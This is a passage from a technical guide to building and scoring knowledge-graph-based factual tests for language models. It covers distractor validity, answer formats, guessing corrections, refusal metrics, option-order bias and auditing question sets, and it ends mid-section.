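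Park and colleagues suggest that models respond erratically to nonsensical statements because these are so unlike their training text. Alternatively, a plausible swap may be easier to refute. A model that has learned that Nairobi is Kenya's capital can use that fact to rule it out as Uganda's, but it has no similar fact for ruling out an obscure entity chosen at random.

The count of 59 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparisons reuse the same 500 facts in eight languages and so are not independent. A score of 70% on 500 statements has a standard error of about two percentage points, so some of the differences could be chance. Gemini's results all went the same way, but they carry less weight because Gemini wrote the sentences it was judging.

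Mislabelling also does not explain the differences between languages well, because the same triples appear in all eight. Llama 3.1 rejected 55.6% and 58.0% of the two kinds of plausible falsehood in German, but only 29.4% and 29.8% in Korean. It also accepted 88.4% of the true statements in Korean, slightly more than in German, so it seems to have answered "true" to most Korean statements whatever their content. Qwen3 14B showed the opposite tendency. It accepted only 21.6% of the true statements in Korean, so its high scores on false statements in that language are weak evidence of knowledge.

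### Treating a partial list as complete

The partial completeness assumption, a compromise between the closed-world and open-world assumptions, is a stricter rule than the lookup. If the graph lists at least one object for a subject and relation, the rule treats every unlisted object as false. If the graph lists none, the rule treats them all as unknown. Nickel and colleagues call this the local closed-world assumption. They consider it valid for birthplaces but not for the films an actor has starred in. It also fails for children, because if the graph lists only one of Obama's two daughters, the rule makes the other a wrong answer.

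For most items, the rule allows the same distractors as the lookup, because a question starts from a triple in the graph, so its subject always has at least one listed object.

The partial completeness assumption does help when the options are subjects. Suppose a question asks which of four people was born in Honolulu, and the correct answer is Obama. The singer Bruno Mars was also born there. If the graph has no birthplace for him, the lookup would allow him as a distractor, but the partial completeness assumption would not, because his birthplace is unknown.

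The rule is also useful for comparing relations, because researchers can measure how often it holds. Galárraga and colleagues did so on a copy of Wikidata from December 2015. For relations whose answers they could not work out automatically, they drew 200 people or films and asked three crowd workers per case to search four web pages for further objects. They kept only unanimous judgements, which were 55% of the total. These are the shares of subjects with at least one listed object whose list was complete:

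| Relation | Complete lists |
|---|---|
| Director of a film | 100% |
| Country of citizenship | 95% |
| Spouse | 88% |
| University or school a person graduated from | 80% |
| Brother | 57% |
| Child | 15% |

The researchers also report 100% for birthplace, father and mother, but this is because they counted a person as complete on each of these relations as soon as Wikidata listed one object.

The other figures are rough. Few people in the sample had a listed child, so the 15% probably comes from a dozen people at most. Four web pages may not mention every spouse or school, which would make the lists look more complete than they were. Wikidata has also grown a lot since 2015. Still, the gap between citizenship and children is large, and it is expected, since most people have one citizenship but many parents have several children.

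Of the people with a spouse listed in Wikidata, 12% had another spouse who was missing from it. An item about one of these people has a second correct answer only if the missing spouse is among the distractors.

Galárraga and colleagues also trained a program to use other facts in the graph to predict which lists are complete. One of its rules is that a film with a listed producer usually has all its directors listed. When the program predicted that a person's list of children was complete, it was right 79% of the time. This is little use to test makers, because nearly all the people with complete lists had no listed children, and a question about a person's child can't be made without a listed child.

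### Counts and completeness statements

A direct remedy is to record that a list is complete. Razniewski and colleagues define a completeness statement as an assertion that the graph contains every true triple of a certain pattern, such as all triples listing Germany's neighbours. Given this statement, any country missing from the list is a safe distractor.

Test makers can also use a known count to check whether a list in the graph is complete. If Germany has nine neighbours according to a reliable source and the graph lists eight, a neighbour is missing. If the graph lists nine, they can treat the list as complete, but they should still read it, because a list with one wrong entry and one missing entry also has nine.

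Such numbers are easier to find than complete lists. Razniewski and colleagues describe work by Mirza and colleagues, who used text patterns to extract the number of children for about 86,200 people in Wikidata. Only about 2,300 of them (2.65%) had all their children listed. That is enough for a test on one relation, but limiting the test to these people would exclude almost everyone. Some graphs also store counts directly, for instance as "number of children". Arnaout, Razniewski and colleagues (2020) note in *Negative Statements Considered Useful* that no popular graph formally links such counts to the lists they describe, so test makers have to match the two themselves.

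### Explicit negative statements

The best evidence that a distractor is wrong would be a statement in the graph that it is false. Wikidata has a few ways to record such statements, but none was designed to supply distractors.

Wikidata editors can enter "no value" to record that a subject has no object for a relation, as with Angela Merkel's children. Arnaout and colleagues report 135,000 of these entries for August 2021, while Razniewski and colleagues report 20,600. Either way, they are a tiny part of Wikidata. More than half of those that Arnaout and colleagues counted belong to two relations, mainly for places in Antarctica that have no country and works that are not sequels. A "no value" entry also can't help with an ordinary question, which asks for a subject's object, because the question would have no correct answer. It can help when the options are subjects, because Merkel is then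 a safe wrong answer to a question about who someone's mother is.

A test maker who used deleted Wikidata statements about people as distractors would mostly be marking true answers as wrong. Arnaout and colleagues examined a random 1,000 of the nearly 500,000 such statements that disappeared between January 2017 and January 2018. More than 82% had only changed form, for example through rewording or a different level of detail. Another 15% were back a year later, and only 3% were false.

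Corrections in Wikipedia are a more promising source of distractors. Razniewski and colleagues describe a method by Karagiannis and colleagues that looks for edits in which only one name or number changes. In their example, an editor replaced Marie Curie with Martin Heinrich Klaproth as the discoverer of uranium. Curie would make a good distractor because people make that mistake. The method has to filter out spelling corrections, synonyms and disputes between editors. It then compares how much support each version has on the web.

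Arnaout and colleagues infer negative statements instead. For Stephen Hawking, their program gathers facts about similar people, such as other physicists, and removes those that the graph also lists for him. The Nobel Prize in Physics remains, so the program concludes that he did not win it. It draws this conclusion only if the graph lists at least one award for him, in line with the partial completeness assumption.

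Test makers choose tempting distractors in much the same way, so this method's error rate is a rough guide to theirs. Crowd workers judged 81% of the inferred negative statements correct, according to Razniewski and colleagues. A later version, which compares a person with the most recent winners of the same prize, reached 91%, so between 9% and 19% of these plausible "false" statements were not clearly false. In a study of everyday concepts, a program that treated every missing fact as false was right 93% of the time, but fewer than 7% of its statements were worth making. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but they suggest that a high rate of correct negatives is easy to reach when most of them are absurd.

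### Facts that exclude one another

Some distractors are certain to be false whatever the graph lacks. Nickel and colleagues name three kinds of rule that give this certainty:

- Types: a person can marry only another person, so a lake can't be anyone's spouse.
- Value ranges: no human is more than three metres tall.
- Exclusion: a person is born in exactly one city, so someone born in Honolulu was not born in Jakarta.

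The first two rules mostly produce distractors that nobody would choose. The exclusion rule is much more useful because it allows tempting ones. Someone who knows that Obama lived in Jakarta as a child may hesitate over that option, but it must be wrong if the key is right.

The rule applies only if the options exclude one another, as two cities do but a city and its state do not. A program can test this by following the graph's "located in" links upward from each option. From Honolulu, it reaches Hawaii and then the United States. It should reject a distractor if the links lead from the key to the distractor or the reverse. This test also catches errors that the lookup misses, but only if the graph has the links.

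Dates can rule out an answer even when a relation has many objects. A person may have attended several universities, but none founded after their death. Adding a date to the question also helps. The answer to "Who was the president of the United States in June 2020?" stays the same when a new president takes office, unlike the answer to "Who is the president of the United States?", and every other president is a safe distractor. To write dated questions like this, test makers need the qualifiers that record when each term began and ended.

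Such rules still need care in borderline cases. One set of instructions for human checkers lists "Alexander Pushkin was influenced by Leo Tolstoy" as a false statement because Pushkin died when Tolstoy was a child. The dates make the claim extremely unlikely but not impossible, whereas a person cannot study after dying.

### Checking distractors by hand

Those instructions come from *CoDEx* (Safavi and Koutra, 2020), the most thorough attempt to make false triples that are both plausible and checked. CoDEx consists of three graphs taken from Wikidata, which researchers use to test programs that predict missing triples. One of the tasks is to tell true triples from false ones.

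To find candidates, Safavi and Koutra used five such programs. Each one received a subject and a relation and ranked the possible objects. An object became a candidate if it met three conditions:

1. It had the same type as the true object.
2. It was among the program's top ten predictions.
3. The resulting triple was not in the CoDEx graph.

These conditions select exactly the triples for which a lookup is unreliable, because a program built to find missing facts had rated them likely and nothing in the graph could refute them. Safavi and Koutra therefore labelled every candidate for the two smaller graphs by hand as true or false, using Wikipedia, Wikidata and web searches. They kept 24,276 triples labelled false. These include (Vatican City, member of, UNESCO), which seems plausible because the Vatican is a UNESCO World Heritage Site, and (Simone de Beauvoir, field of work, astronomy).

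Safavi and Koutra do not report how many candidates were true. That number would be the most useful in the paper for test makers, because they could see from it how often a tempting triple that passes the lookup is a right answer.

Safavi and Koutra measured the quality of their labels by having two other people judge 100 random candidates. These judges agreed with them 89.5% of the time on average. In 81% of the disagreements, Safavi and Koutra had chosen "true" and the other person "false", which is harmless because it only removes a usable distractor. The harmful disagreements, in which they chose "false" and the other person "true", work out to about two in 100 candidates.

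This figure may be too low, because all the annotators followed the same instructions, and two of those instructions favor the label "false". Annotators had to label a claim false if they found no clear support for it. This again applies the closed-world assumption, but to the web instead of the graph. The assumption is much safer there because the web contains far more facts, but it can still fail for obscure people. The other instruction covers occupations and genres. If a person is known mainly as a singer, "guitarist" counts as false even if that person plays the guitar. This may suit a test of the single best description, but if "guitarist" is used as a distractor for "Which of these is an occupation of [X]?", it could be a correct answer.

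The five programs classified 97% to 99% of triples correctly when the false ones were random, but only 80% to 84% when the false ones were the checked triples. Mislabelling can explain little of this drop if the rate of two in 100 is about right. But the same five programs had proposed the candidates, so the accuracy of other programs might have fallen less.

Labelling the 24,276 triples by hand, at one minute each, would take about ten working weeks, not counting the rejected candidates. Safavi and Koutra did not label any triples for their largest graph. A multiple-choice test can be much smaller. At the same pace, checking three distractors for each of 1,000 items would take 50 hours, and the checkers can skip relations where only one option can be true.

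A language model can shorten the list of distractors that people need to check, if it judges each one in a separate step from writing it. Razniewski and colleagues cite a study in which models wrote "Lions live in the ocean" but answered "No" when asked whether lions live there. A model may therefore recognise an error in its own distractor when asked about it. The models in that study are several generations old, but the separate step adds little work. People can then concentrate on the distractors that the model accepts as true or can't refute from a reliable source. The checker, whether a person or a model, should see the finished question as well as the triple, because a loose template can introduce errors that aren't in the triple.

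### Choosing a remedy

Two precautions apply to every relation: comparing all the names of each option with all the names of the true answers, and reading a sample of finished items. The rest depends on why a distractor for that relation might be true:

| Type of relation | Examples | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One object that rarely changes | capital, date of birth | Use distractors of the same type. The key excludes them, so a lookup and a small check by hand are enough. |
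| One object at several levels of detail | place of birth, location | Name the level in the question, and reject any option that contains the key or lies inside it. |
| Several objects, with a known total | parents, neighbouring countries | Keep only subjects whose list matches the total, then use a lookup. |
| Usually one object, sometimes more | citizenship, director of a film | Use a lookup, then check the most tempting distractors by hand. |
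| Several objects, with lists that are often incomplete | children, awards, employers | Find a complete list outside the graph or check every distractor by hand. Otherwise drop the relation. |
| Objects that change | head of government, sports team | Put a date in the question and use the graph's start and end dates. If several answers can hold at once, check the distractors by hand too. |
| Objects without a clear boundary | occupation, genre, material, official language | Write a rule for what counts, choose distractors that are far from the key, and check each one by hand. |
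| Options that are subjects | who was born in Honolulu | Use only subjects with a listed object for the relation, then apply the row that fits the relation. |

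## Presenting the questions and scoring the replies

The same fact can give different scores, depending on how test makers put it to the model and mark the reply. They mostly use four formats. For Uganda's capital, these are:

- Lettered options: the model gets the question with four lettered capitals and replies with a letter.
- Ranking: the model gets four complete statements, one for each capital, and a program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to them.
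- True or false: the model gets one statement, such as "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu", and gives a verdict.
- Open answer: the model gets only the question and has to recall the answer instead of recognising it.

| Format | Score from blind guessing | Access needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 25% with four options | written replies | The model prefers one letter or finds clues in the options. |
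| Ranking | 25% with four statements | the probability of every token | The model gives common names a high probability whatever the subject. |
| True or false | 50% | written replies | The model gives most statements the same verdict. |
| Open answer | close to 0% | written replies and a way to mark them | The marker rejects a correct answer in different words. |

With lettered options, test makers can score the model's written reply or the letter with the highest probability as its next token. The two sometimes disagree. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study in which, when they disagreed, the written replies were more stable under reordering of the options.

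### Correcting for guessing

A score of 70% means less on a true-or-false test than on one with open answers. Suppose that a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. If *c* is the score from blind guessing, the model's expected score is *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*. Solving for *k* gives the correction for guessing:

> *k* = (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

Corrected for guessing, a score of 70% on four-option questions becomes (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 60%. The same score on a true-or-false test becomes 40%.

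The correction for guessing makes little difference when there are many options. Llama-2-13B's score falls from 66.9% to 65.3% on BEAR and from 42.0% to 40.5% on the larger set. The gap between the two sets stays at about 25 points, so the difference in the chance of a lucky guess explains almost none of it. Weak models lose more. The smallest GPT-2 loses about a third of its score, falling from 13.5% to 9.2%.

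If the model can decline to answer, test makers can instead subtract a fraction of the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. The fraction is one third for questions with four options. A model with 600 right answers, 240 wrong ones and 160 refusals gets 600 − 80 = 520 points out of 1,000. Guessing at the 160 would add 40 right answers and 120 wrong ones on average, which would leave the score at 520.

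The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. If a model can always rule out two of the four options and then guesses, it scores about 50%. The formula corrects this to 33%, although the model doesn't know any of the answers for certain. Tempting distractors can push a model below the chance score, which makes the corrected score negative. The formula also assumes that a model with perfect knowledge would score 100%, but mislabelled distractors prevent this. Test makers should therefore publish the uncorrected score as well.

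### Ranking complete statements

BEAR uses the ranking format. With a causal model, multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence. Because the product is tiny, programs add the logarithms instead. The result is the log-likelihood, and the value closest to zero belongs to the likeliest sentence. Wiland and colleagues print these values for "The capital of Uganda is [Y].":

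| Answer | Log-likelihood | Share of the four probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Kampala | −6.2 | 65% |
| Bandar Seri Begawan | −7.1 | 26% |
| Thimphu | −8.4 | 7% |
| Buenos Aires | −9.8 | 2% |

The shares come from converting the log-likelihoods back into probabilities and dividing each by their total. Kampala ranks first, and the size of its lead doesn't affect the score.

A long name has more tokens, and each one lowers the sum of log-probabilities. Wiland and colleagues found that averaging over the tokens to offset this tended to give lower scores. They attribute this to how easy the later tokens of a long word are to predict. If a model splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", the last token is almost certain given the first two, so it raises the average without being evidence for the word. "Gift" is a single token, so its average isn't raised in this way.

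In the Uganda example, suppose the Kampala sentence has 8 tokens and the Bandar Seri Begawan sentence has 12 (the counts are invented). The averages per token are then −0.78 and −0.59, so the wrong capital ranks first. This happens whenever the second sentence has at least 15% more tokens than the first.

Another shortcut is to score only the answer's tokens. This would save time with masked models, which need a separate calculation for each token they score, but Wiland and colleagues report that it lowered accuracy significantly. With causal models, the shortcut fails completely if the answer comes first. In "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]", the country comes before the city, so the model gives it the same probability whichever city follows.

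### The same facts in three formats

Luo, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Assessment of Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, put the same facts to eight models in three formats: true or false, multiple choice with three random distractors, and short answers. Their program accepted a short answer if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it. The models could also decline, so the researchers calculated two shares:

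- Precision is the share of correct replies among the questions that the model answered.
- Recall is the share of correct replies among all the questions.

ChatGPT had these results on Google-RE, a set of facts about people's dates of birth, birthplaces and places of death. The ranges cover different ways of wording the questions:

| Format | Precision | Precision corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
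| True or false | 77% | 54–55% |
| Multiple choice | 51–64% | 34–52% |
| Short answer | 2–20% | 2–20% |

These scores are now only of historical interest, but the differences between formats are still instructive. Guessing accounts for much of the gap between true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, but little of the gap between multiple-choice and short-answer questions. The easy random distractors probably explain part of the second gap, and strict marking may explain some of it too. A program that only checks whether one text contains the other would reject "August 4, 1961" if the reference answer were "4 August 1961".

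Wording also affected the scores. ChatGPT's precision on short answers was 20% for ordinary questions but 2–5% for fill-in-the-blank sentences. Luo and colleagues note that the models often declined to fill the blank or repeated the symbol that marked it.

A low score can also mean that a model did not follow the instructions. LLaMA-7B had a precision of about 1% on true-or-false questions, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Alpaca, the same model with extra training in following instructions, reached 61–65%. That training was not meant to teach facts about people's births and deaths, so most of the difference must come from how the models replied.

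### Counting refusals

Precision rewards a model for answering only the questions it finds easy, while recall treats a refusal as an error. Luo and colleagues combine them in the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). This simplifies to:

> F1 = correct ÷ (correct + wrong + half of the refusals)

A refusal therefore carries half the penalty of a wrong answer. The choice of metric can change how models rank. On Google-RE, FLAN-T5-XL had a higher average precision than FLAN-Alpaca (42.7% against 34.9%) but a lower F1 score (30.6% against 34.9%), because it declined to answer more often.

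F1 still encourages guessing. Replacing a refusal with a guess raises the score if the chance of being right is more than half the current F1. Blind guessing therefore helps any model with an F1 below 50% on four-option questions, or below 100% on true-or-false questions.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs*, present GraphEval, which offers "I don't know" as a third verdict on true-or-false statements. They give three reasons for avoiding multiple choice:

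- Models learn facts mostly from plain statements.
- The same question can get different replies with different options. Obama's birthplace might come with Chicago, New York and Los Angeles, or with China, Japan and Russia.
- Letters are harder to predict for the small classifier that GraphEval uses.

The second reason also applies to true-or-false tests, because "Obama was born in Chicago" is harder to reject than "Obama was born in China". The third applies only to tests that use such a classifier.

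GraphEval uses nearly 17 million triples from DBpedia. GPT-4 wrote a statement template for each of the 633 relations, and people reviewed and refined the templates. To make false statements, a program replaced an entity or the relation at random. The researchers asked each model about 2,000 true and 2,000 corrupted triples, three times each, and took the majority answer. They trained a classifier to predict the model's replies from its internal activity, so they could estimate the model's performance on the whole graph without generating millions of replies. This requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

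The combined metric compares each true triple with the corrupted versions of it:

> score = the larger of 0 and (*T* − *F*)

*T* is 1 if the verdict on the true triple is acceptable and 0 otherwise. *F* is the share of corrupted versions with an unacceptable verdict. A model that accepts the true triple and wrongly accepts one of four corrupted ones scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Liu and colleagues calculate the score in three ways:

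- For correctness, only the right verdict is acceptable.
- For truthfulness, "I don't know" is acceptable too.
- For informativeness, any verdict except "I don't know" is acceptable.

Comparing the results with two simple strategies makes them easier to interpret:

| Model or strategy | Truthfulness | Informativeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "true" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
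| Llama-2-70B | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.959 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.056 | 0.867 | 0.024 |

Llama-2-70B replied "I don't know" to 3,536 of its 4,000 statements, which made it both the most truthful and the least correct model in the study. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at recognising what they don't know. But the 13-billion-parameter model of the same family declined only 104 times, and a model five times its size is unlikely to know almost nothing. The 70B model's correctness score therefore mostly reflects its tendency to decline.

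Gemma-2B seems to give true and false statements the same verdict. Random verdicts would give a correctness of 0.25, about ten times Gemma-2B's score.

Llama-2-13B's score of 0.959 is hard to trust. In one place, the paper defines the label "True" as a correct reply, and by that definition the model got only 2,100 of the 4,000 statements right.

Metrics differ in how they treat refusals, so test makers should publish the numbers of correct, wrong and declined answers. Readers can then calculate whichever metric they prefer.

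### The order of the options

When Yang and colleagues shuffled the options in their medical questions, the average accuracy of the two models they tested changed by less than one point. But individual answers may still have changed, because new errors can cancel out new successes in an average.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show how to measure such changes. They ask each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appears once at each letter. For Uganda, Kampala would be A, B, C and D in turn. A model that always chooses Kampala uses each letter once, while one that always chooses A names four different capitals. The researchers measure two things:

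- The flip rate is the share of questions for which the chosen answer changes with the order.
- The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among the answers to those questions.

Multiplying the two factors gives the standard deviation of the letters' shares among all the answers. Suppose a model changes its answer on half the questions, and its replies to those questions are 70% A and 10% each B, C and D. The skew is 0.26, so the overall figure is 0.13. A model that changes its answer more often but spreads its choices more evenly could have the same overall figure, so the researchers recommend publishing both factors.

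They tested 41 open models on 12 sets of questions. On the sets with at least three options, accuracy differed by 16.7 points on average between the best and the worst letter for the key. They compared two remedies:

- Estimating a model's preference for each letter and dividing it out reduced the difference to 9.6 points. About as many answers still changed with the order.
- Asking each question in one order and its reverse, then multiplying each option's two probabilities, reduced the difference to 8.2 points. It also removed about a third of the changes. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points.

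Using both remedies reduced the difference to 5.3 points. Both need the model's probabilities, but any test maker can rotate the options and average the scores.

Stronger models are much less sensitive to order. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the options of US law school admission questions changed 0.5–6.2% of the answers of leading models and 25–30% of those of small ones. The changes did not favour any position. Ok and colleagues also asked three recent OpenAI models the same questions again without changing the order:

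| Model | Answers that changed when the question was repeated | Answers that changed when the options moved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers clearly more often when the options were reordered. For the other two models, most of the apparent sensitivity to order is ordinary variation between replies.

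*Bits or permutations?* cites a study by Tamba that detected position bias in four commercial models only where their accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. When accuracy is near 100%, a model makes too few errors to reveal a bias. Shuffling the answer options once is therefore enough for an easy test of a strong model, but a comparison of small models needs every rotation of the options.

### Guessing from the options alone

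A model can sometimes find the key without the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed models only the four options for each question in a Ukrainian examination for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the key 38.3% of the time. It was tested on each of the 11,990 items eight times, with the options in random order, and chose the key all eight times for 1,419 of them. Random guessing would be expected to do this for fewer than one item.

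Ovcharov removed the items that Haiku had guessed correctly in at least five of eight trials. Without seeing the questions, Haiku then scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Filtering a test with one model therefore doesn't stop a better model from guessing the answers.

These scores could in principle come from a preference for certain letters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the questions, but it answered A to 92% of the items, and A was the correct answer more often than any other letter. To control for letter preference, Ovcharov put the correct answer at each letter in turn and averaged the four scores. A model that ignores the content then averages exactly 25%. GPT-5.6 still scored 26.5 points above that and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24 points above, while 14 of the 18 models tested were within about 3 points of it.

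The legal options were complete statements of law, so a model could spot the one that sounded right. On a second legal test, with options such as "i and iii", the same method showed no advantage over chance. The names in a knowledge-graph test contain less information than a legal statement, but a set of names can still hint at the answer. Kampala, Entebbe, Jinja and Mbarara are all in Uganda, but only Kampala is a national capital, so a model could guess both the question and its answer.

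BEAR avoids this because its answers are balanced and all the items on a relation share the same options. Test makers who choose distractors separately for each item don't have this protection, so they should run the test once without the questions.

This check matters most for distractors written by a language model. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, a broad set of four-option exam questions. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4 Turbo had written extra distractors to bring the total to ten options, although guessing would give only 10%. The options therefore contain clues to the answer, but these results don't show that a model uses them when it can also see the question.

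### Matching open answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, which leaves out the options. The tested model writes an answer, and a second model compares it with the reference answer. The second model only has to determine whether, for example, "Czechia" and "the Czech Republic" are the same country, so it doesn't need to be able to answer the question itself.

They tested the idea on difficult mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers exactly. They compared several ways of scoring one model with those checks, using Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

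| Method | Agreement with exact checking |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by a model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| True-or-false verdicts on each option separately | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Ranking the options by probability | 0.07 |

Most of the disagreements for multiple choice were problems that the model got right with options but couldn't solve without them. The low figure for ranking is weak evidence about factual tests. When a program only measures the probability of each option, the model can't work through a problem, but it doesn't need to do that to name Uganda's capital.

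For science and general exam questions, small matching models agreed with human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other. But the researchers had to discard more than half of the questions, because many were too vague without their options or had several correct answers. "Where was Barack Obama born?" also has more than one correct answer, so a matching model with "Hawaii" as the reference might reject "Honolulu".

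Matching cost no more to run than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when given options. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could earn undeserved credit with a vague reply or a list of guesses. Test makers can reduce that risk by asking for one answer and rejecting replies that give more than one.

### Open questions with several correct answers

Chandak and colleagues say that their results don't cover questions with several correct answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) built a test for such questions in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. It has 12,000 questions of the form "Name one country through which the river flows", each with one, two, four or six correct answers. Most of the facts come from Wikidata. GPT-4o marks a reply correct if it matches any listed answer, and its judgements agreed closely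 with people's on a sample of 300.

The list of correct answers to an open question has to be complete. A missing answer does more harm there than in a multiple-choice test. If the list for Germany omits the Czech Republic, the error affects an open question every time a model names that country, but a multiple-choice question only when the country is among the options. After automatic filters had removed 92.4% of the data, ten experts corrected errors, added missing answers and dropped another 19% of the subjects.

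Questions with more correct answers are also easier. Someone who picks a European country at random has about a 20% chance of naming one of Germany's nine neighbours. In Wang and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-70B scored 48.0% on questions with one correct answer and 61.7% on those with six. Test makers should therefore report scores separately for each number of correct answers.

A common way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the replies agree. Llama's estimated confidence fell from 51.3% on questions with one correct answer to 35.9% on questions with six, even as its accuracy rose. If "Poland" and "France" are both correct, a model that gives each half the time gets a low confidence score despite always being right. Adding up the probabilities of all the sampled answers, instead of relying on the most common one, separated right answers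 from wrong ones slightly better.

Test makers can also ask for every correct answer. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) does this with lettered options and the instruction to select all that apply. With four options, there are 15 possible selections of at least one letter, so a blind guess is exactly right about 7% of the time. Option order can also affect scores in this format. Claude 3 Haiku (2024) lost 24 points on exact matches when the researchers shuffled the options.

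Without options, the question becomes "List all the countries that border Germany." Luo and colleagues used this form for relations with many objects and describe marking partial lists as an open problem. One solution is to calculate precision and recall for each list. A reply that names eight of the nine neighbours and adds Italy scores 8/9, or 89%, on both, whereas all-or-nothing marking would give it zero.

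## Auditing a question set and correcting its score

These scoring methods assume that the key is right and every distractor is wrong. An audit measures how often that is true. Test makers check a sample of finished items by hand, estimate the error rate of the whole set, and calculate the highest score possible on the set.

### The audit step by step

1. Draw items at random within each relation, and note how many items the relation has in the full set.
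2. Have two people check each item separately. They see the question and its options without the key, and mark every option as true, false or undetermined, using sources outside the graph. They also note faults in the wording.
3. Measure how often the two agree, before they discuss anything.
4. Settle the disagreements by discussion or with a third person, and record the cause of each error.
5. Calculate separate error rates for keys, distractors and wording, each with an interval.

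The checkers should not see the answer key, because someone who knows that Poland is the expected answer may confirm Poland and barely look at Austria. Their sources also have to be independent of the graph. For example, they can't use Wikipedia as an independent check on DBpedia, because software extracts DBpedia's data from Wikipedia.

Sampling within relations matters because error rates differ a lot between them. *KGEval* (2016), which presents a method for estimating the accuracy of whole graphs, recommends measuring each relation separately for the same reason. But if test makers check the same number of items for every relation, they have to weight each relation's result by its size. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from a cybersecurity test. Its researchers rechecked 90 of 1,400 labels, taking more from the doubtful categories, and found two errors,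 or 2.2%. Both were in a category with 149 labels, so the weighted estimate is 0.85%. The researchers don't treat this as an upper limit, because the categories where they found no errors may still contain some.

Checking all the options in one question is faster than checking the same number of distractors scattered across different questions. Once a checker has found a list of Germany's neighbours, they can check the other options in seconds. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes the same saving in audits of graphs, where researchers draw groups of related triples and limit how many they check in each group.

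Raw agreement overstates the checkers' reliability when nearly every distractor is false. Suppose two checkers judge 200 distractors and each marks six as true, with four in common. They agree on 196, or 98%, but they would agree on about 94.2% if each had marked six at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Here it is (0.980 − 0.942) ÷ (1 − 0.942), or about 0.66.

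### An error rate with an interval

Suppose that after discussion six of the 200 distractors turn out to be true. The error rate is 3%, but another sample would have given a different figure. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) recommends publishing such rates with a confidence interval, and using the interval to decide how many cases to check. The Wilson interval, whose formula appears in *CogniLoad* (2025), suits small rates:

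> [*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √((*p*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/(4*n*)) ÷ *n*)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the error rate in the sample, *n* is the number of distractors checked, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For six errors in 200 distractors, the interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%.

The simpler Wald interval, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), gives 0.6% to 5.4%. *Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set* (2019) prefers the Wilson interval because it is more accurate. When a sample contains no errors, the Wald interval is zero to zero, however small the sample. Ten four-option items contain 30 distractors, and if none of them has an error, the Wilson interval still goes up to 11%. Checking ten items per relation can therefore expose a bad relation, but it isn't enough to establish that a relation is good.

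Narrowing the interval to about one percentage point either side of 3% requires checking about 1,100 distractors. At a minute each, this would take each checker about 18 hours.

### What audits have found

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 sets used to test systems that answer questions from a knowledge graph. The questions are open-ended, so they have no distractors. Two people reviewed each question and resolved disagreements by discussion.

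| Question set | Graph | Questions checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBaseQA | Freebase | 60 | 99% |
| CFQ | Freebase | 60 | 72% |
| GraphQuestions | Freebase | 60 | 70% |
| KQAPro | Freebase and Wikidata | 60 | 67% |
| CSQA | Wikidata | 60 | 65% |
| ComplexQuestions | Freebase | 60 | 63% |
| QALD-9-Plus | DBpedia and Wikidata | 60 | 63% |
| QALD-9 | DBpedia | 60 | 62% |
| WebQSP | Freebase | 100 | 52% |
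| CWQ | Freebase | 300 | 49% |
| Dynamic-KGQA | YAGO | 60 | 45% |
| SimpleDBpediaQA | DBpedia | 60 | 43% |
| LC-QuAD 1.0 and 2.0 | DBpedia and Wikidata | 60 | 38% |
| GrailQA | Freebase | 60 | 30% |
| MetaQA | WikiMovies | 60 | 20% |

The researchers give the average as 57%, although the rows of their table average 56%. Each sample had only 60 questions, so the figures for individual datasets are rough. The share for Dynamic-KGQA, for example, could be anywhere from 33% to 58%. Two entries also look like mistakes. The text gives 25% for MetaQA, and the table gives 98.67% for FreeBaseQA, which no whole number of questions out of 60 can produce.

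The errors had several causes:

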